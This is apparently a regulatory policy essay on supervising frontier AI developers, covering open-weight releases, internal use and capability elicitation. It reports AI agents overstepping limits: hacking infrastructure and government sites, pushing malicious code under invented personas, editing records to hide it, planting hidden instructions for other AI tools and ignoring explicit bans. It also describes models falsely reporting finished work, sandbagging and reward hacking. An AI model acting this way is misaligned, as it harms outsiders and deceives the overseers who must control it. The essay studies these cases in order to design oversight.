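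The supervisor should therefore apply the words to the consequences of the release, and ask what harm is foreseeable while people continue to use the model. This also helps answer how far ahead an examiner should look, which the bank agencies left open. The natural period for marginal risk runs from publication until an equivalent model is available, while for absolute risk it lasts as long as the ability remains useful to criminals.

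Even with a better reading of the words, a developer of a frontier model would need to notify the supervisor before publishing the weights, because a matter requiring attention has little value after publication. Thirty days, the US government's window for testing closed models, may be a workable notice period. During that time the examiner could require more tests or, in an urgent case, seek a temporary order against publication.

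Many supporters of openness would object to having to ask an official before publishing anything. American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech but have not settled whether model weights qualify. A legislature would therefore have to authorise the notice period explicitly, keep it short and apply it only to models that could plausibly have dangerous abilities. If the supervisor did not act before the period ended, the developer should be free to publish.

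After the weights are released, the supervisor can still reduce the damage. It can require the developer to stop offering the files, warn the people most at risk and help them prepare. It can also require better tests before the next release.

### Ruling on a model below the open frontier

The developers in these three rulings are invented. One plans to publish a model that runs on a single server. The developer has removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model is clearly weaker in both areas than two models that have been available to download for six months.

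The supervisor should make no finding. The developer looked for danger as a careful company would, and a delay would protect almost nobody, because a criminal could use one of the stronger models instead. The harm limb might still be arguable, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not excuse a developer for providing dangerous information merely because another AI model also provides it. But the prudence limb is not met, which is enough to rule out a finding.

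The ruling could change if the two stronger models needed expensive servers and the new one ran on a phone, since many more people could then use it for harm. It would also change if the developer had tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests, because the developer would not know whether its model was weaker. In that case, the supervisor should issue an observation, or a matter requiring attention if earlier models gave reason to suspect a serious danger.

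### Ruling on a model level with the open frontier

Here the modified model's scores match those of the best open model within the margin of error. The developer has tested the modified model thoroughly, and both models are below the danger thresholds in the developer's published framework.

The examiner would probably issue an observation. A second model of equal ability can still add some risk, because it may be cheaper to run, and a margin of several percentage points could hide a real difference. The examiner might suggest that the developer offer the model through its own servers for a few weeks before publishing the weights, and filter the training data for its next model. Filtering costs little, but the best evidence for it comes from small models, and an examiner could not yet call it a generally accepted standard.

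Suppose instead that both models exceed the threshold at which the developer's framework requires strict monitoring of users. The developer cannot do this monitoring once it publishes the weights. The supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention before publication, because a rival's earlier release does not cancel the developer's promise. The developer would have a better defence if its published framework allowed for this situation, but it would still have to show that its release added very little risk.

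### Ruling on a model above the open frontier

The third developer's model is far better at hacking than any model the public can download. The developer's own tests show that, without refusals, the model can break into well-defended networks. The developer still plans to publish the weights next week, arguing that a competitor will probably release something similar within four months.

The supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention and, if the developer will not wait, seek a temporary order. Most experts surveyed in 2023 opposed the open release of powerful models unless the developer could show that they were sufficiently safe, and this developer's tests suggest that its model is not. Harm is reasonably foreseeable because the tests identify both the model's ability and how it could be used in an attack. The developer could offer the model through its own servers while an outside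 evaluator reviewed the test results and software companies repaired the flaws the model could find. Most customers would lose little, but researchers who need the weights would have to wait.

Publishing the weights despite the warning would justify an unsafe-practice finding against the developer. In the earlier example, publication raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 0.7%. That is seven times the risk under prudent conduct, even if the difference lasts only four months.

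The supervisor would make no finding if the model were ahead only in a harmless skill, such as translation, and the developer had checked that the model's dangerous abilities had not grown. If a competitor published an equivalent model during the notice period, the supervisor would treat the release as level with the open frontier. If the developer had tested carefully and found no dangerous ability, but outsiders later drew one out with a method that did not exist at the time, the release would not have been imprudent. The supervisor should then require the developer to use the new method in its next round of tests.

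## Internal use without outside review

A developer usually uses a new model internally before deciding whether to release it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and look for faults in other software. At this stage no customer can complain about it and no independent researcher can test it, so outsiders know only what the company tells them. Informed people disagree about whether a developer can prudently use a model this way without an outside review of the risks.

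### How much work the models do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also said it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

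A follow-up report in November showed further growth. In October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

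Part of the improvement may come from better delegation, because researchers changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents. The Rundown AI also reports a different measure from Anthropic, which estimates that Claude models led 26% of the work of developing its AI in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings.

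OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what workers in business functions did with Codex, the company's coding agent. Some of these workers, such as accountants, may therefore be running code that no engineer has read.

The version that staff use can also differ from the one customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Companies accept weaker safeguards because the users are employees rather than anonymous customers.

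### How a model can do harm before its release

Theft is the simplest danger. The weights are on the developer's computers as soon as training ends, and the developer could no more recall a stolen copy than a published one. A thief might even get a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, and so would have no refusals to train out. An insider can also do damage without stealing anything. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could turn an internal system towards harmful goals, deliberately or through badly written instructions.

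Contractors sometimes have access too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in bioweapon filtering on the platforms where contractors give Anthropic feedback on its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

An agent may also act on a real system in ways nobody asked for. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

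Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on other organisations' websites and servers. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. The disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

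Anthropic investigated itself. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had read. Most of the cases came from evaluations, and in October the company was still scanning its records of internal use. Anthropic's account, like the UK AI Security Institute's tests that summer, is good evidence that such actions happen, but not of how often they happen in ordinary work. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour.

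The least familiar danger is that a model passes its flaws to its successor. This could happen if agents running on the current model write the next model's training code, select its training data and grade its answers. If the current model tends to hide its failures, it may give good grades to answers that hide failures, and the next model will then learn to do the same, even if nobody intends it.

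More agents also mean more work for the people who check them. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a month to training code, one in 1,000 contains a subtle flaw, and human reviewers catch 90% of the flaws. One flaw a month gets through. If the agents then make 30,000 changes a month and the same reviewers, now rushed, catch only 70% of the flaws, nine get through, a ninefold increase from three times as many changes.

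### What the three laws reach

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require transparency reports at release. They have separate provisions on internal use by large developers, which Kwon and Casper describe in detail.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Review risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally" | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life |
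| What the framework covers | Catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model getting round oversight | The developer's risk tiers and its criteria for accepting risk |
| Regular reports | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months | A Model Report, if the model counts as placed on the market |
| Incidents | The report must state whether internal use was involved | Serious incidents at any stage, even if the developer never releases the model |

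Neither state defines "extensively". The word might refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results, so two developers could reasonably disagree about when the duty begins. Both laws also require only summaries of the risk assessments, not the test results behind them, and neither gives officials a way to verify what a company writes. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register, so its officials will know which companies to ask.

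Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU AI Act would cover most models doing real work inside a company, even if they are never released. The Act covers general-purpose models once a provider places them on the market. One of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, and the Act defines putting into service to include the provider's "own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify.

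They also complain that European regulators would see only a high-level framework for internal models, because the detailed Model Report is due when a model goes on the market. These two points are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due as well. Nobody has tested the question, and a supervisor should not rely on the broader reading until a court or the Commission confirms it.

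Another problem is that internal systems change constantly. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February, with more training on its own code and access to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it never has to update its assessment. This resembles the series of small updates discussed earlier under shortened testing, except that here the company has no release date at which it must stop and compare.

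*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes a single reporting standard meant to satisfy all three laws. A developer would write a risk report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that this was safe. The report could generally concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Information about insider threats would mainly go to regulators in confidence. No regulator is known to have adopted the standard, but an examiner could suggest it to a developer unsure what to write.

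### Six weeks of use and a three-month report

Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Suppose a developer files its summary under SB 53 on 1 January and starts using a similar model the next day. It announces the model six weeks later, on 13 February, but the next summary is not due until 1 April. The regulator could learn of the model from the announcement, nearly seven weeks before receiving the summary.

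If a model is equally likely to enter use on any day of a 91-day quarter, the chance that no summary falls due in the following six weeks is (91 − 42)/91, or about 54%. Developers can also set another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, so the gap between summaries could be longer. Anthropic was free to tell officials about Mythos Preview earlier, but the quarterly duty alone did not guarantee that they would hear in time.

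According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October. At that rate, they would run for 171 workdays per researcher in six weeks (thirty working days).

The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter, such as 72 hours, but they help only once the company knows about an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes an incident from January 2026 that the company did not find until August.

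More frequent summaries would help, but it would be better to require a developer to notify the supervisor within a few days of starting extensive use of a substantially more capable model. The developer would not have to write a new summary every month when nothing had changed. The notice could be a page long and list the model's main abilities, its number of users and the systems it can reach. A supervisor with continuous access could then decide whether to ask for more.

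### The developers' case

The best argument for leaving internal use alone is that it is a form of research. A developer learns how a model behaves by using it, and a few hundred employees on company computers are a much safer first group of users than the public. If officials had to approve a model before anyone used it, they would delay the work that reveals its faults. Kwon and Casper accept that badly designed rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

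But the same task can be both research and ordinary production. An agent that repairs a training program does useful work for the company while its developers learn about the agent. Other industries don't exempt dangerous research from oversight. American drug companies, for example, must submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a drug on people. So the argument supports lighter oversight of small trials more than an exemption for all internal use.

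Developers also have commercial and security reasons for secrecy. An outside reviewer may see training methods that would be very valuable to a rival, and a leak could speed up a less careful competitor. Giving more people access to the weights also gives a thief more people to bribe or deceive. These concerns justify restrictions on how a reviewer works. For example, a reviewer can read records on the company's own machines without taking away a copy of the model.

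Speed is the developers' most practical concern. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If that is right, a developer that has to wait for reviewers loses some of the advantage of a better model. OpenAI adds that automated researchers could also do safety research, so a delay might slow that work too.

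Judging by OpenAI's own records, some restrictions seem to be less of a burden than they first appear. In August, the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers offset about 85% of that decline by running other models on the spare machines. The replacement work may have been less valuable, and OpenAI still lost research time on its best model. But an examiner estimating the burden of a restriction should count the difference in value between the original work and its replacement, not the whole value of the machines.

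### The case for review

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, made an early and detailed case for governing internal use. It focuses on two dangers. In the first, a developer automates AI research with a model that it doesn't know is scheming, meaning that the model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model gains access to more resources as the company gives it more work. In the second, a company uses its models to improve its models so quickly that it gains enormous power before the public or the government notices.

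Under these proposals, developers would test for scheming before internal use, limit who may use the most advanced systems, and set up a board and a separate team to oversee internal deployment. They would also write a system card before internal use, share it with selected staff and government agencies, and work with the government to plan for emergencies. These measures would make internal decisions more careful. But most of the oversight would take place inside the company, and only the information shared with government would help an outsider find out whether the measures had worked.

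Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a better argument for involving outsiders. The company published a risk report in February, but later admitted it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems. An outside reviewer could have missed the platforms too, but would not have started from the company's own list of what to check.

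Anthropic also found the January incident because of an outside review. Its first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of records. Staff found them while assembling transcripts to share with METR. METR had not yet examined the transcripts, so preparing for its review was enough to expose the mistake.

METR's review of Anthropic is the best working example so far. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.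 A supervisor needs to hear about such disagreements, because an early warning is useless if the company recognises it late.

The review also had serious limits. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the missing evidence mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement, whereas a supervisor could read the full version.

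An 11-week review also takes too long to complete before each new model enters use. If METR had started its review on the first day of a six-week period of internal use, it would have finished five weeks after the period ended. Evaluators who stay inside the company can learn once how it works and then follow each new model as it enters use.

Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* are close to this. They would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside frontier companies, and they would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

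The wait would give SB 53's summaries time to arrive. If a developer files every 91 days, a 60-day wait has about a two-in-three chance of including a filing date, and a 90-day wait would almost always include one. The developer would lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose work with the old model proceeds at 1.9 times the historical rate and the new model would raise this to 2.2. A 75-day wait then loses 75 × 0.3, or 22.5 days of progress at the historical rate, which researchers could make up in about ten days with the new model. If the new model would instead double the pace to 3.8, the loss is more than five weeks of work at the new pace. A larger jump between models increases the progress lost by waiting, but it also gives reviewers more to check.

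OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The company wants developers, itself included, to be required to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI. No US or European law requires the wait or permanent evaluators inside companies, so for now a supervisor could not fault a developer merely for declining Amodei's plan.

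### What staff may tell an evaluator

Outside review depends on employees who feel free to answer questions. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

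The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

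Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have good reasons to control how staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it has chosen, and employees can break such a policy while raising a genuine concern. An examiner would ask to see the policy, the messages and any earlier cases the company treated differently.

The dispute shows why the rules need to be clear before a review begins. The company should state in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator and through which channel, and promise not to punish staff for honest answers given that way. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful model. Anthropic shared extensive private information with METR and protected its secrets mainly by editing the published report. If a developer instead restricts what staff may say in interviews, the evaluator may never learn what was withheld.

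State law only partly protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns, and protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in the RAISE Act. Dismissing an employee would not in itself meet the supervisory test, which covers dangerous practices, not employment disputes. But if staff had stopped telling evaluators about serious faults, the examiner should give little weight to a favourable review.

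### Ruling on a small research trial

The developers in these rulings are invented. In the first case, twenty researchers use a new model for two weeks in a sealed environment. The model cannot reach the internet or change the company's training code, and the developer records everything the model does. The developer has run quick tests for dangerous abilities but has not consulted anyone outside the company.

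The supervisor should make no finding. The trial is research in the ordinary sense, and its results will help the developer decide whether wider use is safe. Requiring outside review at this stage would add little protection. The trial also probably would not count as extensive internal use under state law.

The ruling would change if nobody had checked that the environment was sealed. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it. The supervisor should issue an observation for an unchecked environment, or a matter requiring attention if the model was good enough at hacking to threaten outside systems.

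Trials also tend to grow. If another team joins each week and the model gradually gains access to more tools, extensive use has no clear start date. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many people may take part, what the model may access and when the trial ends. If the trial exceeds any of these limits, the developer should reassess the risks.

### Ruling on company-wide use

In this case, a developer gives all 4,000 employees its new model two months before release. The model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, and it can read email, browse the web and change live software. The developer assessed the risks first, as its framework requires. Each agent can reach only the systems its user needs, and a monitoring team can stop an agent within minutes. No outside evaluator has reviewed the arrangement.

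The supervisor would likely issue an observation. State law requires a review of the risk assessment before extensive use, and the experts surveyed in 2023 wanted companies to treat internal deployment much like external deployment. This developer did most of what they asked. Neither the law nor common practice yet requires an outsider to examine internal use, although the auditors promised under the White House accord may change this. The examiner could suggest that an evaluator inspect the agents' permissions and a sample of their records.

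If the developer had skipped the risk assessment, the supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention, because this would be a substantive breach of state law. The same would apply if the developer had failed to arrange an outside review promised in its published framework. Complying with the law would not be enough if the monitoring team saw only a third of the agents and the rest shared a password to important systems. The examiner could point to the model's hacking ability, its route to outside networks and the missing safeguard. OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face shows that agents can follow such a route. Limiting permissions and extending the monitoring would be a small burden compared with that risk.

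A finding of unsafe practice would need stronger facts. For example, the developer might know that some agents had already broken into an outside company's network, but leave the rest unmonitored because a pause would delay the launch. If a pause would prevent most of the remaining risk of a catastrophic attack, that risk is abnormal.

### Ruling on use to build the next model

The third developer uses its best model to build a successor. Agents write most of the training code, choose the data and grade the new model's answers. Other copies of the same model review the code, and people read only the summaries those copies write. In earlier tests the model sometimes claimed to have finished work it had not done. The developer plans to sell the successor to companies that run power grids, and has arranged no outside review.

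The supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention because the developer imprudently relied on the model's own account of its work after learning that such accounts could be false. The lack of an outside reviewer would not be enough to justify this, since no accepted standard requires one. Both state laws already require large developers to address the risk that a model gets around oversight, so the developer cannot say it had no notice.

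An independent check would also take little staff time. In the earlier example, agents made 10,000 changes a month, ten of which contained a subtle flaw. People reading a random 5% of the changes, at half an hour each, would need 250 hours a month, less than two full-time jobs. Such a sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one flawed change in the first month and a 79% chance over three months. The developer could do better by concentrating the review on code that grades the successor or controls its training data.

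Harm is harder to show here than in the case of company-wide use. The examiner has to explain how a flaw could survive training, go undetected in pre-release tests and contribute to a catastrophe. The model's false reports, its control over grading and its planned use in power grids together make that sequence reasonably foreseeable. A general fear of scheming would not be enough. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which is a reason not to assume the worst.

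The finding should require people, or a system built separately, to check changes to the training code, data and grading. An outside evaluator should review these checks before the successor begins helping with research, because any flaw could then spread to another generation. The supervisor should not impose a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days unless a legislature adopts one. A developer that completes good checks in three weeks should be able to proceed.

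If people had checked the sensitive changes from the start and found no serious faults, the supervisor would issue only an observation suggesting an outside review. The supervisor would be justified in making an unsafe-practice finding if agents had disabled the monitoring, managers had kept training to meet a launch date, and the missing controls would have removed most of the danger. The managers could not easily argue that stopping was impractical, because OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

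## Deliberately drawing out dangerous capabilities

A supervisor would have little reason to fault a developer for careful elicitation, even though it may look like the most alarming of the five practices. In elicitation, the developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as it can. The supervisor would be more concerned about a developer that skips this work, since that developer may not know what the model it sells can do.

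### Why a half-hearted test understates risk

When a model completes a dangerous task, the tester knows it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have run out of time, needed a tool it didn't have, misunderstood the instructions or refused. It might even have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

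*More compute, more capability*, from the UK institute AISI, reports how well agents performed on hacking tasks under different token limits. It measures ability as a time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from about two hours to about 14 hours when the limit increased from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million.

Using the smaller limit, AISI had earlier estimated that this measure was doubling every 4.7 months. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so a tester who kept to the smaller limit might wait 13 months to see a score that current models could already reach. Suppose a developer's framework requires strict safeguards once a model can handle eight-hour hacking tasks. A developer that tested with the smaller limit would conclude that it didn't need those safeguards, even though the larger limit would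 show that it did.

More computing time does not always improve a model's score. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as in programming. AISI says that until recently many hacking agents stopped improving early, so testing them with a small budget did little harm. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a method that was adequate two years ago may now be badly misleading. An examiner can learn a lot by asking whether the model's score was still rising when the test ended.

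### What the European code requires and what developers report

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them. The code's examples broadly cover more computing time, better tools and supporting software, better prompting, and further training. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation skills of the criminals they are worried about and test the model with the kinds of tools their customers will have.

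The Future of Life Institute compared this requirement with what eight developers had reported about their leading models of 2025. Three described their methods.

| Category | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Larger or flexible budgets in hacking, weapons and alignment tests | 12 attempts at hacking tasks, repeated attempts at AI research tasks | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks, 50 in tests for deception |
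| Tools and supporting software | Hacking and weapons tests | Tools in hacking tests, other software "where relevant" | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
| Prompting | Weapons tests, with prompts revised after studying failures | "Where relevant" | Weapons and hacking tests |
| Further training | A version without refusals in weapons tests | A version without refusals, tests not specified | None reported |

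Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no elicitation methods. They may have done work they did not publish, and the comparison is about a year old. But Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of the models compared, so they could not add safeguards later if they had underestimated the danger. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might before releasing it, which shows that a developer of open models can do this work.

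Under the prudence limb, an examiner could not fault a developer for missing last month's best technique. A more basic requirement is that the test match what a plausible criminal could do, because a test that assumes a weaker attacker cannot support a conclusion about safety. Such a test need not be expensive. Even if every token were billed at Claude Fable 5's list price for output, $50 per million, a 50-million-token attempt would cost $2,500, and one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost $250,000.

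The same comparison limits what an examiner can demand. If a model becomes dangerous only after $20 million of further training, and the only people likely to misuse it are amateurs, the result is weak evidence about the risk. The developer should still record it, because the price of computing falls and somebody may steal the further-trained model.

### What trials with people add

Elicitation shows what experts can get a model to do, but not whether an amateur could use it to make a weapon. Trials with people test this more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory using either AI models or only the internet. The tasks were stand-ins for steps in producing a virus.

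The two groups did not differ significantly on the core tasks. About 5.2% of those with AI help completed them all, compared with 6.6% of those without it (roughly four people versus five). This is reassuring because models of that period already did well on written biology tests. An examiner should therefore be slow to treat a high test score as proof that harm is foreseeable.

But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI help did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

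The trial also used models from mid-2025, and its participants drew out only the capabilities that beginners could. A developer releasing a much stronger model in December 2026 could not rely on the trial to justify weak safeguards. A good trial takes months, so a developer will usually have to base its first decision on tests that deliberately draw out the model's capabilities, then use trials to correct its assumptions about what the test results mean for real people.

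### How elicitation can cause harm

Critics can reasonably object that the work creates some of the dangers it is meant to find. Somebody might steal a version of the model that was trained not to refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack, and that it would help criminals if evaluators' knowledge of how to get past safeguards leaked. Biology tests can produce hazardous text even when everyone involved is honest.

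Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately produced a badly behaved model by training it on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and was willing to interfere with its own rewards and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Another AI model simulated all the responses from outside systems, so the attacks affected no real systems. Anthropic learned that substantial cheating during training can lead to much wider misbehaviour, which it could not have shown so clearly with a well-behaved model.

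The danger that worries people most is that a test will spill into the real world, and in July 2026 one did.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. It did both deliberately, to find out what the models could do at their most capable.

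Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get other people's AI coding tools to follow hidden instructions. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

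The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

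AISI had set up the test environment to include the internet, so no agent escaped from it. The institute described its settings as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations" and admitted it had not reconsidered them quickly enough as models improved.

### Why the agents attacked outsiders

AISI's first explanation was that the agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its instructions. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also attacked in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so better prompts would not have been enough.

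AISI then replayed the worst case with simulated responses. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 different statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When the team questioned the model separately, it increasingly answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm somebody, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after they added an explicit instruction not to.

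Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding tool that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Anthropic reached a similar view in August, and also blamed the model's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. By October, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) had reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

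AISI tested eight recent models in 100 simulated scenarios it had built, and six sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's newer models did so less often or not at all, but they also more often suspected an alignment test. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

The replays suggest that telling an agent to stay in scope cannot replace a barrier that stops it from leaving. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its original runs. If an explicit ban had stopped all but 12% of those, as in the replays, about 2.5% of runs would still have gone out of scope, or 25 in a campaign of 1,000. This estimate is rough because the ban in the replays appeared in a summary, while testers would normally put it in the prompt.

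### What the testers changed

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. In four incidents, an outside partner's tests had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic widened its search for similar incidents, scanning about 481 million transcripts, and found no others as serious.

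Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of precautions. AISI also paused its highest-risk tests. It tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

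The institute now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, a view it published with its October findings (AISI, 2026). This is the right principle for a supervisor too, because the test is meant to find out how the model behaves.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Virologists have had a similar argument for more than a decade. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered a bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked them to leave details out of their papers, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The US government paused funding for some such experiments in 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and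 ordered a new pause in 2025.

Supporters said the work would help watch for pandemics and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that the benefits were speculative and that one laboratory accident could kill millions. AI developers face the same problem of creating a danger to study it. In both fields, the people who want to do the work are poorly placed to judge alone whether it is worth the risk.

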